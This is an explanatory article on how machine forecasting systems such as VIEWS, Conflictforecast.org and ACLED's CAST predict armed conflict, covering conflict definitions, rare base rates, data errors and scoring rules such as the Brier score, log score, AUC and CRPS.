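# How well machine forecasting systems predict armed conflict and rare political violence

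## What a conflict forecast predicts

Conflict forecasting uses past data to estimate where political violence will occur, how likely it is and how many people it will kill. Forecasts come from statistical models, machine-learning systems that find patterns in large datasets and, more recently, large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Much of the demand comes from governments and international bodies such as the United Nations. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) date the growth of this demand to a 2017 report in which the UN and the World Bank called for procedures that link early warning to early action. They consider it more realistic to use forecasts to soften the consequences of an escalation than to prevent one.

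A forecast can be checked only if it names an event, a place, a period and a horizon, which is the time between the forecaster's latest data and the period being forecast. A forecast that a country "faces a high risk of war" is too vague to check. Hegre and colleagues specified all four elements in a forecasting challenge they organised. Thirteen teams had to predict how many people would die in armed conflicts involving a state, as counted by one named dataset, in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They made predictions for the world's countries or for grid squares in Africa and the Middle East, which measure about 55 kilometres on a side near the equator. The data stopped in April 2024, so the horizon ran from three to fourteen months. Every element matters. For example, some violence in Nigeria next month is close to certain, but violence in a particular grid square there usually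 is not.

### Two records of violence

The event is the hardest element to define, and most forecasters use the definitions of one of two organisations that record violence. One is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its central category is state-based armed conflict, in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force over an "incompatibility" and at least 25 people die in the fighting within a calendar year. An incompatibility is a stated disagreement over who should govern a country or control a territory. A conflict with 1,000 or more battle-related deaths in a year counts as a war, and one with 25 to 999 as minor. The count includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment.

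UCDP has two other categories, each with the same minimum of 25 deaths a year. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised armed groups, none of which is a government. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or a formally organised group. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* gives Ukraine and Sudan as examples of state-based violence, cartel battles in Mexico as an example of non-state violence, and Tanzania's 2025 crackdown on protesters as an example of one-sided violence. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) added a separate category for protests in which loosely organised civilians challenge a state and there are at least 25 casualties in a year.

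The other record is ACLED, short for Armed Conflict Location & Event Data. It began in 2010 as a small academic project on Africa and is now an independent organisation with worldwide coverage. Each entry covers a single event on one day at one named place, and battles are included even if nobody dies. The codebook has six event types: battles, explosions and other remote violence, violence against civilians, riots, protests, and "strategic developments" such as arrests or peace agreements. ACLED publishes new data every week. It does not group events into wars or campaigns, leaving that to the user.

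The choice of record depends on the question. Forecasting next month's riots requires ACLED, while a yearly count of wars going back to 1946 has to come from UCDP. In the codebook for its event data, UCDP says it aims for comparability across places and years rather than the most complete picture of any one conflict. UCDP releases its full data annually, which is slow for monthly forecasting, but it also issues provisional "candidate" events each month.

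Neither organisation counts every death. UCDP's coders count only deaths they can verify in some way. ACLED records the most conservative figure where reports conflict, and zero where they give no figure. A forecast therefore predicts what coders will later record, which can fall well short of the actual death toll. In Mexico, for example, recorded deaths from organised crime fell in 2025, but UCDP cautions that disappearances rose, and that in the state of Sinaloa they were comparable in number to recorded homicides.

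### At war or at peace

Mexico is also the clearest case of a country whose status depends on the definition. UCDP's *Mexico* entry on conflict over the government covers the Zapatista rising in Chiapas in 1994 and a campaign by a Marxist group, the EPR, in 1996. After that, the fighting caused fewer than 25 deaths a year. Since 2006 the government has fought the drug cartels with soldiers as well as police, and many people have died, but UCDP does not count this as state-based conflict because it finds no incompatibility. The cartels have not declared that they want to take over the government or break away from the country.

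UCDP records fights among the cartels as non-state conflict. Its *Jalisco Cartel New Generation* page for that cartel and one rival, the Zetas Vieja Escuela, lists 1,596 deaths, all of them non-state. Government forces first appear as perpetrators of one-sided violence in 2014, when they killed 32 civilians in several separate events, according to UCDP's *Government of Mexico*. ACLED's *Conflict Index* for the year to November 2025 places Mexico among the ten countries with the most severe violence in the world. A model of state-based deaths could therefore give Mexico a risk close to zero, a model of ACLED events could put it near the top, and both could be right. The legal classification has also changed. The Rule of Law in Armed Conflicts portal (RULAC) had classed the army's fights with two cartels, and the fight between those cartels, as armed conflicts under international law, but its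 notice *Mexico* (2022) withdrew that classification in December 2022.

Smaller accidents of counting can also decide the matter. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, gives several cases:

- Thirty deaths between June and September make that year a year of conflict. The same thirty deaths between November and February may leave both years at peace, because neither reaches 25.
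- Two rebel groups whose clashes with the government kill 20 people each do not make a conflict, since the threshold applies to each pair of opponents separately.
- One bomb can be enough, as at Omagh in Northern Ireland in 1998.

UCDP assigns a state-based conflict to the country whose government or territory is in dispute, regardless of where the fighting takes place. Its standard example is the United States' conflict with al-Qaeda, which it lists under the United States although most of the fighting took place in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A conflict listed under a country therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fighting took place there.

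### Continuing violence and new violence

A conflict forecast can predict either the incidence of violence or its onset. Incidence means that there is violence in a given place and period, whether new or continuing, as in Sudan in 2025, in the third year of a civil war. Onset means that violence starts after a stated period of peace, such as a rebellion in a country that has had none for ten years.

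Researchers choose the length of that quiet period. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers six versions, in which a conflict that resumes counts as an onset after 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 years of inactivity. Mexico was in conflict in 1994, below the threshold in 1995 and in conflict again in 1996, so 1996 is an onset under the one-year rule but not under the two-year rule.

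A forecaster must also decide whether a country already at war can have another onset. In one of the datasets that Öberg and colleagues describe, a country with a civil war under way cannot, so a second rebellion in another province is not counted. Another dataset tracks each conflict separately, so one country can have several onsets in a single year. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses the broader term "escalation" for any increase in a conflict's intensity, which includes onsets as well as the worsening of existing conflicts. Two systems that both "predict conflict onset" may therefore be predicting different things, and nobody can compare their success rates without first comparing their definitions.

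The frequency of an event matters as much as its definition. The base rate is how often an event happens in a defined set of cases. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, counted 40 new civil conflicts in 1,310 country-years between 2000 and 2009 (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The base rate of about 3 percent is the starting estimate for a country in this set when nothing else is known about it.

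Rewording a question can change its base rate a lot. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of AI forecasting agents, used 40 questions built on ACLED data, each about one type of event in one country over 30 days. Half asked whether the number of events would rise above a baseline by any amount, and 5 of those 20 resolved yes. The other half asked whether the number would exceed ten times its average over the past 360 days, and none of those resolved yes.

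Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks the cases that see violence above the cases that do not. If a system gave 20 percent to the countries where fighting broke out and 2 percent to those that stayed quiet, it discriminated well. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match what happened. If a forecast is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred cases given 10 percent should see violence. A forecast can have one quality without the other. A forecaster who gave every country 3 percent in every year from 2000 to 2009 would have been well calibrated over the whole set but would not have shown which countries were at greater risk.

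The opposite error appears when Ward and colleagues use James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known 2003 model of civil war to forecast the same ten years. The model ranked countries somewhat better than chance, but its probabilities added up to about 81 onsets, twice the 40 that occurred. The error came partly from the method, which raised a country's probability of onset for each additional year it stayed at peace.

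### How rare violence is in the data

By most measures 2025 was an exceptionally violent year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records 65 state-based conflicts, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, and eight were between states. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in total, including 76,500 in one-sided violence and 14,500 in non-state conflicts. Yet the state-based conflicts took place in only 35 countries, fewer than one in five of the world's states, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same data.

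Death counts of zero become more common as the units get smaller. In the data behind the VIEWS challenge, 87 percent of country-months (one country observed for one month) have a death count of zero. For the grid squares of Africa and the Middle East, two of the more violent regions of the world, the share is 99 percent. Deaths are also heavily concentrated. According to Uppsala University, the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 percent of the world's battle-related deaths in 2025.

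A forecaster who always answered "no deaths" would therefore be right 87 percent of the time for countries and 99 percent of the time for grid squares. Always answering "no" would also be correct for 35 of the 40 ACLED questions. A high percentage of correct answers is weak evidence of forecasting skill in this field.

Rarity also affects what a model learns. Many models are trained to minimize their average error on past data. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that such a model is unlikely to predict an onset, because correctly predicting one lowers the average error too little to make up for the risk of false alarms. For a quiet place, the forecast with the lowest expected error is zero or close to it, even though a warning would be most useful there.

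An average can hide how deadly the worst outcomes could be. A place with a 60 percent chance of two deaths and a place with a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths both have an expected toll of 1.2, but only the second could see a massacre. Hegre and colleagues therefore let their contestants submit up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month, which together describe how likely each outcome is, including rare and very deadly ones. Conflict forecasts now give a probability that violence occurs, a single expected number of deaths, or a range of outcomes with a probability for each.

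### From war lists to monthly forecasts

Scholars were counting wars long before they tried to forecast them. Ward and colleagues trace quantitative conflict research to Lewis Fry Richardson's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, published in 1960, which listed more than 300 wars between 1820 and 1949. Richardson included any violent conflict above a set threshold, whereas earlier lists had relied on legal documents or on the wars of great nations. Little of the book dealt with prediction, presumably because Richardson doubted that the data and computing power it needed would ever exist. In 1963 J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War project at the University of Michigan, which made the country-year the usual unit of study and 1,000 battle deaths the usual threshold for war. Many civil conflicts of the early 1990s did not fit the project's categories, and by the early 2000s UCDP and the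 Peace Research Institute Oslo, which used a lower threshold, had become the leading data suppliers.

Few scholars worked on forecasting for most of this time. Scholars fitted models to past wars in order to explain them and seldom tested the models on later years, so they could overlook how poorly a model predicted. Many variables in the Fearon and Laitin model were statistically significant, but when Ward and colleagues re-ran it and treated any probability of 10 percent or more as a warning, the model correctly flagged 15 of the 40 onsets and raised 245 false alarms.

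The US government largely drove the push towards real forecasts. It funded the Political Instability Task Force, a research group whose global model Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010. Its defence research agency also supported a model by Ward and colleagues that made monthly predictions six months ahead. By then, software could code events from electronic news reports, and projects such as ACLED were recording each event's date and location, so forecasters no longer had to work with whole countries and whole years. Since 2018, public systems such as VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, have issued new forecasts every month, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

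## How event records become a risk estimate

VIEWS forecasts published in December 2025 put the expected death toll for 2026 at 28,300 in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 4,300 in Sudan, according to Polskie Radio. Such forecasts start with reports of individual clashes and attacks. People code the reports as events, software totals them by place and month, and statistical models estimate what usually follows such totals.

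### From reports to monthly totals

UCDP codes the events for VIEWS from news media and the reports of international organisations. Many of UCDP's official definitions apply to whole calendar years, so the monthly forecasts depend on its provisional candidate events. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) explains that a candidate event, unlike an official one, can be included even if the conflict has not caused 25 deaths that year or nobody has stated an incompatibility. Coders can also include an event when it is unclear who the parties were, if it seems likely to qualify for the final dataset.

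Software then adds up the deaths for each country or grid square in each month. UCDP records only violent events, so forecasters have to fill in zeros for the places and months without any. They also have to decide what to do with vague reports. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) explain in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* how they do this for their forecasting website, Conflictforecast.org. If coders know only the country in which people died, the deaths count towards the national total but not towards any grid square.

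The totals then become predictors, the numbers a model takes as input. Many measure how recent the violence was. The original VIEWS models used the formula 2^(−m/12), where m is the number of months without conflict. The result is 1 for a country in conflict now, 0.5 after one year of peace and 0.25 after two. Other predictors give the deaths in each of the past few months, or the violence in neighbouring areas.

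Training a model means finding rules that connect predictors at one date with deaths at a later date. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each month they forecast. One model used data up to October 2017 to forecast December 2018, fourteen months later. It could learn only from predictors dated August 2016 or earlier, because outcomes fourteen months after any later date were not yet known. At longer horizons, the most recent example a model can learn from is older.

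### VIEWS

VIEWS forecasts the number of deaths in each of the next 36 months, for countries and for grid squares. It began in 2018 by forecasting the probability of conflict in Africa and switched to death counts in 2022. The team's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes the design. For the country forecasts, the team built 48 models, each pairing a set of predictors with an algorithm. Most of the algorithms use decision trees, which are explained below under Conflictforecast.org.

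The simplest set has five predictors: last month's deaths, the population and, for each of UCDP's three types of violence, the time since a month with at least five deaths. Every other set includes these five. One has about 60 predictors, most of them on democracy and political institutions. Another has about 40, including migration, foreign aid and military spending. The models for grid squares use local information such as the distance to a border or a diamond deposit, drought during the growing season, and recent protests. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that entirely new software now produces the forecasts, and that the predictors include ACLED's data, although the system forecasts deaths as UCDP counts them.

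The VIEWS team combines many models because each one misses some risks. In 2018, its protest-based model gave low probabilities to the Central African Republic and Chad, two conflict-prone countries. A model based on past violence would rate both higher, but it has little relevant data where protests are the first sign of trouble, as they were in Syria in 2011.

The easiest way to combine the models is to average them. For countries, the 2022 version instead learned how much weight each model deserved:

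1. The team trained all the models on data from 1990 to 2012 and used them to predict 2013 to 2016.
2. A program drew up 100 random sets of weights and measured how far each weighted forecast was from the deaths that UCDP recorded in 2013–2016.
3. The program mixed pairs of sets to produce new ones, favouring those with smaller errors, and repeated this over many generations. Programmers call this a genetic algorithm.
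4. The team retrained the models on data up to 2016 and applied the weights to 2017–2020.

The weights have to come from years the models did not train on. Otherwise, a model that memorised its training data would receive too much weight.

### Conflictforecast.org

Conflictforecast.org combines news coverage with the record of past violence. Mueller and colleagues collect articles from 1989 onwards that mention a country or its capital in the title or opening paragraph. The collection contains more than five million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the Associated Press, BBC Monitoring and LatinNews. A model cannot use that much text directly, so they reduce it to 15 numbers for each country and month.

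The researchers use a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats every article as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of probabilities for words. A topic about economics would give high probabilities to "inflation" and "investment". The researchers don't define the topics in advance. The program assigns the words in each article to topics, estimates which words tend to occur together, and repeats the process to improve the fit. An article might be 60 percent military, 30 percent politics and 10 percent economics. The researchers average these shares over all the articles about a country in a given month. They chose a small number of topics so that no topic would describe just one war or region, and they named the topics afterwards to help readers.

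ViEWS, which uses the same kind of topics in some of its models, gives Burkina Faso in 2017 as an example. In January, civilian life and sport took up much more of the coverage than armed conflict, but by April armed conflict was the largest topic. News about ordinary life, which an event dataset such as ACLED's would not pick up, is also informative because it tends to go with a lower risk of violence. To keep one unusual month from distorting the forecast, Mueller and colleagues also include older news, reducing its weight by 20 percent a month, so articles from three months ago count for about half as much as new ones.

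The topic shares and the history of violence then go into a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first separate countries with deaths in the past year from those without, and then divide the peaceful countries by how much of their news is about the military. Each branch ends in a group of similar cases. If violence followed in 4 of the 80 cases in a group, the tree estimates a 5 percent risk for any new case that falls into it. A single tree can easily pick up accidental patterns, so a random forest builds hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the cases and a random selection of the predictors, and averages their estimates.

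The website publishes the probability of at least one death, the probability of armed conflict and the expected deaths per head. National forecasts treat the next three months or the next twelve as a single period. Armed conflict here means at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month, or 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. The forecasts do not cover invasions of one country by another.

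Each national forecast comes in two versions, one that uses only the news and one that also uses the history of violence. The combined version relies mainly on past violence and reacts little to changes in the news. The version based on news alone is less accurate on average, but it reacts more strongly when coverage of a long-peaceful country changes. It also comes out in the first week of the month, while the combined version comes out only after UCDP releases new data around the 20th.

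### CAST

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts the number of violent events, not deaths, in every country and its provinces. It covers battles, explosions and other remote violence, and violence against civilians. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts that cover the next six four-week periods, or 24 weeks, though its guide for programmers, *CAST endpoint*, gives the range as six months.

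The predictors come mostly from ACLED's own data. They include recent events of each type, violence in neighbouring provinces, how many armed groups are active, and any peace agreements in the previous six months. CAST adds population, infant mortality, political institutions and the time of year. Its algorithm, gradient boosting, also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first trees predict 10 events for a province that had 16, the next tree is trained to account for the missing 6. ACLED uses a version designed for data with many zeros.

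CAST makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, and these may not agree. For example, the forecasts for a country's provinces might add up to 20 events while the forecast for the country is 26. CAST then adjusts all the forecasts as little as possible to make the totals match.

ACLED also publishes a high and a low figure based on the size of past errors. Suppose that in 95 percent of earlier periods the actual number of events in a province was between 8 below the forecast and 15 above it. A new forecast of 20 would then have a range of 12 to 35. This works well as long as future errors resemble past ones. If a province has been quiet since 2018, when the data begin, its past forecast errors will have been small, so its range will be narrow even if a war is about to start there.

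### Whether anyone will die, and how many

Most death counts are zero and a few are enormous, so they are hard to fit with a single model. Many forecasters therefore use a hurdle model, which has two stages. The first estimates the probability that anyone will be killed and is trained on all past cases. The second estimates how many people will die if anyone does, and is trained only on cases with at least one death. Forecasters separate the two estimates because the causes of an outbreak of violence may differ from the causes of a high death toll.

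Suppose the first model gives a grid square a 5 percent chance of at least one death next month, and the second predicts an average of 12 deaths if there is any violence. The simplest way to combine the two numbers, which VIEWS used in 2022, is to multiply them. The result, 0.6 deaths, is only an average.

Mittermaier and colleagues instead produce a set of 1,000 possible death counts, as the VIEWS challenge allowed. They use the probability from the first model to decide how many of the 1,000 should be above zero. With a 5 percent chance of violence, 950 are zeros and the other 50 are random draws from the second model's predictions. In this invented example, the 50 draws take only four different values:

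| Deaths in the month | Draws out of 1,000 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 95% |
| 1 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 150 | 2 | 0.2% |

The average is still 0.6, and half of it comes from the two draws of 150 deaths. The chance of 25 or more deaths is 1 percent, which an aid agency might well want to know. A range covering the middle 90 percent of the draws would run from zero to zero, so even a forecast with a range can fail to show the danger in a place like this.

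Mittermaier and colleagues considered multiplying each draw by the probability, but that would have produced fractions of a death and no zeros. Their method performed better in testing. It also leaves a small chance of violence everywhere, because every set of draws includes at least one above zero. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 percent of the draws were zero, but a significant number of people died. The forecast had not ruled this out, but it would have been of little use as a warning.

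### What newer designs add

The second model in a hurdle design has to predict a range of possible death counts, but an ordinary decision tree keeps only the average of each group of cases. If four similar cases had 1, 1, 2 and 96 deaths, the tree predicts 25, which is far from all four. A quantile regression forest, one of the methods that Mittermaier and colleagues tested, keeps all four values. The method they used most often, natural gradient boosting, assumes a general shape for the distribution and predicts its centre and spread for each place and month. Their model ranked first among the grid-square entries in the VIEWS challenge.

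Other researchers have tried to forecast conflict without hand-made predictors such as the time since the last conflict. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) treats the history of violence as a series of monthly images in which each pixel is a grid square and its brightness is the number of deaths. A neural network called HydraNet learns how the pattern changes from one image to the next. One part of the network detects patterns across neighbouring squares, while another retains information about earlier months. HydraNet forecasts all three UCDP types of violence together, up to 36 months ahead, using only data on past deaths.

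*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) starts with many predictors, filters out the less useful ones and feeds the rest into a small neural network that uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. The last stage is a formula for death counts that makes special allowance for zeros. Users can see which predictors the model kept, which is harder with most neural networks.

Forecasters can also search the past for similar episodes. One entry in the VIEWS challenge compared a country's recent death counts with sequences in the historical record. It used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that a rise over four months can match a similar rise over six. It then used what happened after the closest matches to estimate what might happen next.

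ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, looks for patterns in space as well as time. The study compares it with VIEWS along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares and ShapeFinder in 8, while 7 squares actually had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. This is a single example, chosen by ShapeFinder's developers, but it shows how a forecast that relies heavily on recent events can reproduce their pattern.

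### Why recent violence dominates

Past violence is the most important input in nearly all of these systems. In the 2022 VIEWS models, it ranked above every other kind of predictor. For grid squares, deaths over the past six months mattered most for forecasts one month ahead, and total deaths over one to three years for forecasts further ahead. A commercial set of monthly political risk ratings improved the forecasts very slightly.

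Part of the reason is that wars usually continue. In the VIEWS data, most months with deaths follow another month with deaths in the same country. Fighting damages the economy and the state, spreads weapons and deepens hostility between groups, all of which make more fighting likely there and nearby.

The other part is that most data on economies and political institutions come out once a year, for whole countries, and change slowly. Conflictforecast.org, for example, has to use the same population figure for all twelve months of a year. Such data can help show which countries are at greater risk, but not why violence would start in May rather than March. Death counts are among the few data that change every month and differ from one district to the next. Von der Maase argues that they also stand in for things that nobody measures at that level of detail, such as a breakdown of local authority,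 a failing ceasefire or a sudden rise in religious tension. On this view, past deaths predict future deaths partly because both have the same unrecorded causes.

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) conclude that forecasters should take simple models more seriously. In their tests, models that used only recent outcomes did at least as well as more complex ones, and adding economic and political variables often made no difference or made the forecasts worse. These results are good evidence about average accuracy, but weaker evidence about places with no recent violence, where such models have almost no information to use.

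### Errors in the records

A system that relies so heavily on recent death counts needs those counts to be accurate, and some are wrong because deaths are assigned to the wrong month. UCDP recorded about 48,000 deaths on the Ethiopia-Eritrea border between January and June 2000 but could not date the individual events. The software behind the 2022 VIEWS models assigned them all to June. It also put the entire Rwandan genocide in May 1994, although the killing took place in both April and May, and it created false peaks in Syria by assigning annual totals to single months. The models were therefore learning from sudden jumps in violence that did not match the real timing of the deaths. The VIEWS team found these problems and prepared a correction.

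Revisions to event records are harder to avoid. Models train mostly on final data, but their latest inputs are candidate events, which UCDP may later change or remove. The most recent months, which usually affect the forecast most, are therefore the least reliable part of the record. In the VIEWS challenge, for example, contestants had final data through 2023 but only candidate data for January to April 2024.

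UCDP leaves out deaths that its coders cannot verify, and nobody knows how many. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and Hegre 2024; final version Vesco et al. 2026) uses the judgement of UCDP's own coders to estimate a range of plausible death tolls for each recorded figure, depending on the type of violence. Forecasts of recorded deaths would still show correctly where violence was rising if the share of deaths that goes unrecorded stayed constant, but that share changes when reporters leave an area or a phone network fails. The recorded death toll then falls, and a model will treat this as a decline in violence.

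Mittermaier and colleagues consider the details of recorded events accurate enough for monthly forecasts by grid square. They worry more about which events get reported, since that depends on what editors find newsworthy and whether information can reach a reporter.

Uneven coverage affects Conflictforecast.org twice, because both its articles and its death counts depend largely on the media. About 70 percent of the articles in its breakdown by source come from BBC Monitoring, which concentrates on Asia and Africa. The researchers added LatinNews to improve their coverage of Latin America, but it supplies less than 1 percent of the articles. Mueller and colleagues report that censorship caused no obvious failures when their model predicted outbreaks after long periods of peace. That is somewhat reassuring, but the test could include only outbreaks that UCDP had recorded, and censorship can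 keep outbreaks out of that record too.

A forecast can also change when conditions in the country have not. Conflictforecast.org re-estimates its topics every month, which alters the topic shares for past years too. VIEWS gives some countries a new code when their borders change, so its data treat Ethiopia as two countries, one before and one after Eritrea's independence in 1993. Unless someone links the two codes, the later Ethiopia appears to have no history of war before 1993.

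Such changes can be difficult to tell from real ones. VIEWS's forecast for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled in a single month in late 2025, which PRIO (2025) attributed to a rapid decline in security there. That may well be right, since UCDP had already recorded about 7,200 deaths there in 2025. But a batch of late reports about earlier fighting would have raised the forecast in the same way. To tell which had happened, a user would need to compare the data behind the old and new forecasts.

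## How forecasts of rare events are scored

Conflict forecasts need different scores because some are probabilities and others are counts of events or deaths. People who use forecasts also want to know different things, such as whether a system ranked the right countries highest, whether its probabilities were accurate, or how many of its warnings were false alarms. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, especially when the event is rare.

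### Warnings and false alarms

The simplest way to score probabilities is to choose a threshold, such as 10 percent, and treat every forecast above it as a warning. A warning followed by violence is a true positive, and a warning followed by peace is a false positive. Violence without a warning is a false negative, and peace without a warning is a true negative. Three rates follow from these counts:

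- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of outbreaks that had a warning.
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of peaceful cases that had a warning.
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of warnings that came true.

Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, describe a model that forecast the outbreak of civil war one year ahead. A civil war here means at least 1,000 battle deaths. The model used newspaper topics and whether the country already had a smaller armed conflict. On data it had not trained on, it reached a recall of almost 90 percent at a false positive rate of 20 percent, which was a good result for the time. But civil war broke out in only about 2 percent of country-years. In 1,000 country-years, the forecasts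 would look like this:

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| No warning | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 214 warnings came true, a precision of about 8 percent, or about 12 warnings for each outbreak the model caught. Mueller and Rauh's article at one point defines the false positive rate as the share of warnings that did not come true, but that share is 92 percent. A reader who mistook the model's false positive rate for that share would expect four out of five warnings to be right.

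The general formula shows how precision depends on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the same classifier had to find an event with a base rate of 0.2 percent. Among 10,000 country-years, it would catch 18 of 20 outbreaks and raise 1,996 false alarms. Its recall and false positive rate would be unchanged, but its precision would fall to about 0.9 percent, or 112 warnings for each outbreak caught. To restore a precision of 8 percent, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

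Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more outbreaks. The best balance depends on what each kind of error would cost.

### Ranking cases across all thresholds

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers usually summarise it by the area under the curve, or AUC:

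AUC = probability that a randomly chosen outbreak had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen peaceful case, counting ties as half

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one about 0.5. Suppose two countries had outbreaks, with forecasts of 30 and 4 percent, while three stayed peaceful, with forecasts of 10, 3 and 1 percent. There are six ways to pair a country that had an outbreak with one that stayed peaceful. The country with the outbreak had the higher forecast in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

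AUC measures only discrimination. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the forecasts would no longer be calibrated. AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so when events are rare, a system with a high AUC can still produce a very large number of false alarms.

A precision-recall curve shows false alarms because it plots precision against recall at every threshold. A random ranking has a precision roughly equal to the base rate. A precision of 8 percent is therefore about four times that of a random ranking when the base rate is 2 percent, but no better than chance when the base rate is 8 percent.

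The usual summary of this curve is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each outbreak, going down the list from the highest forecast. In the example above, the precision is 1 at the first outbreak and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUC. If there were ten peaceful countries at each of the three forecast levels instead of one, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the average precision would fall to 0.58 because ten false alarms would come before the second outbreak.

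Average precision gives a better idea of what it would be like to act on the warnings, but its scores are not fairly comparable across datasets with different base rates.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The Brier score and the log score both use the probabilities directly, without a threshold. Let f be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better on both:

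Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Log score = average of −[o × ln f + (1 − o) × ln(1 − f)]

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, counting war as 1 and peace as 0. A 10 percent forecast of war has a squared error of 0.81 if war breaks out and 0.01 if the country stays at peace. The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the penalty grows as that probability falls.

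Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. They can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. This table gives the average scores over many cases when the true risk is 1 percent:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
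| 1% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.01030 | 0.065 |

When the true risk is 1 percent, a forecast of 1 percent does best on both scores. But a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3 percent, even though zero rules out an event that happens once in every hundred cases. If the true risk is r and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is r(1 − r) + (f − r)², and lower is better. Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it grows with the distance between the forecast and the true risk. Zero is one percentage point from the true risk, while 3 percent is two points away. By the same formula, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast that is more than twice the true risk.

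In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers it a serious flaw that the score can favor a forecast of zero for an event that sometimes happens. In Jewson's example, the true risk is 10 percent and the competing forecasts are zero and 25 percent. The forecast of zero gets the better Brier score, but Jewson calls it "a disaster" because the event keeps happening. Jewson acknowledges that the argument rests on an intuition that ratios between probabilities matter more than differences. Jewson recommends replacing the Brier score with one based on the likelihood, which is the probability the forecasts gave to everything that happened. The log score is such a measure.

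The argument is persuasive for conflict forecasts, where wrongly forecasting zero can leave people unprepared for a war. The Brier scores also call for caution because all four in the table are close to 0.01, which may look excellent to someone who does not know how rare the event is. Forecasters can address this by reporting a skill score, 1 − (the system's Brier score ÷ the Brier score of a simple baseline). The skill score is zero if the system does only as well as the baseline, which could be a forecast that gives every case the base rate.

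If an event occurs after a system gave it a probability of zero, the system's average log score becomes infinite, however good its other forecasts were. A system can therefore rank last just because it rounded 0.04 percent down to zero. Until such an event occurs, forecasts of zero receive a perfect log score. If the true risk is 1 percent, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 cases will include no event, and when the risk is lower, it takes far more data to reveal the problem with forecasting zero.

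Hegre and colleagues avoid infinite penalties in the VIEWS challenge. They sort each contestant's 1,000 possible death counts into 11 ranges, from zero to more than 1,000 deaths, and then add one to the tally in each range. Each range therefore has a probability of at least 1 in 1,011. They use logarithms to base 2, so the worst possible penalty is just under 10. This adjustment means the score is no longer strictly proper.

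### Scoring a range of death tolls

The main score in the VIEWS challenge is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a full range of possible death tolls with the recorded one:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the toll will be x or lower, and y is the recorded toll. The term 1(x ≥ y) equals 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The formula takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome at every possible toll, squares it and adds up the results. The score is in deaths, and lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of 20 deaths scores 30 when 50 people die. A forecast with a range scores best when the range is narrow and contains the recorded toll.

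The CRPS is measured in deaths, so small risks barely affect it. The forecast for the invented grid square in the description of hurdle models gave a 95 percent chance of no deaths and a 0.2 percent chance of 150. If that forecast were exactly right, its average CRPS over many months would be 0.593, compared with 0.600 for a forecast of zero every month, an improvement of about 1 percent. On the VIEWS version of the log score, the improvement would be about a quarter.

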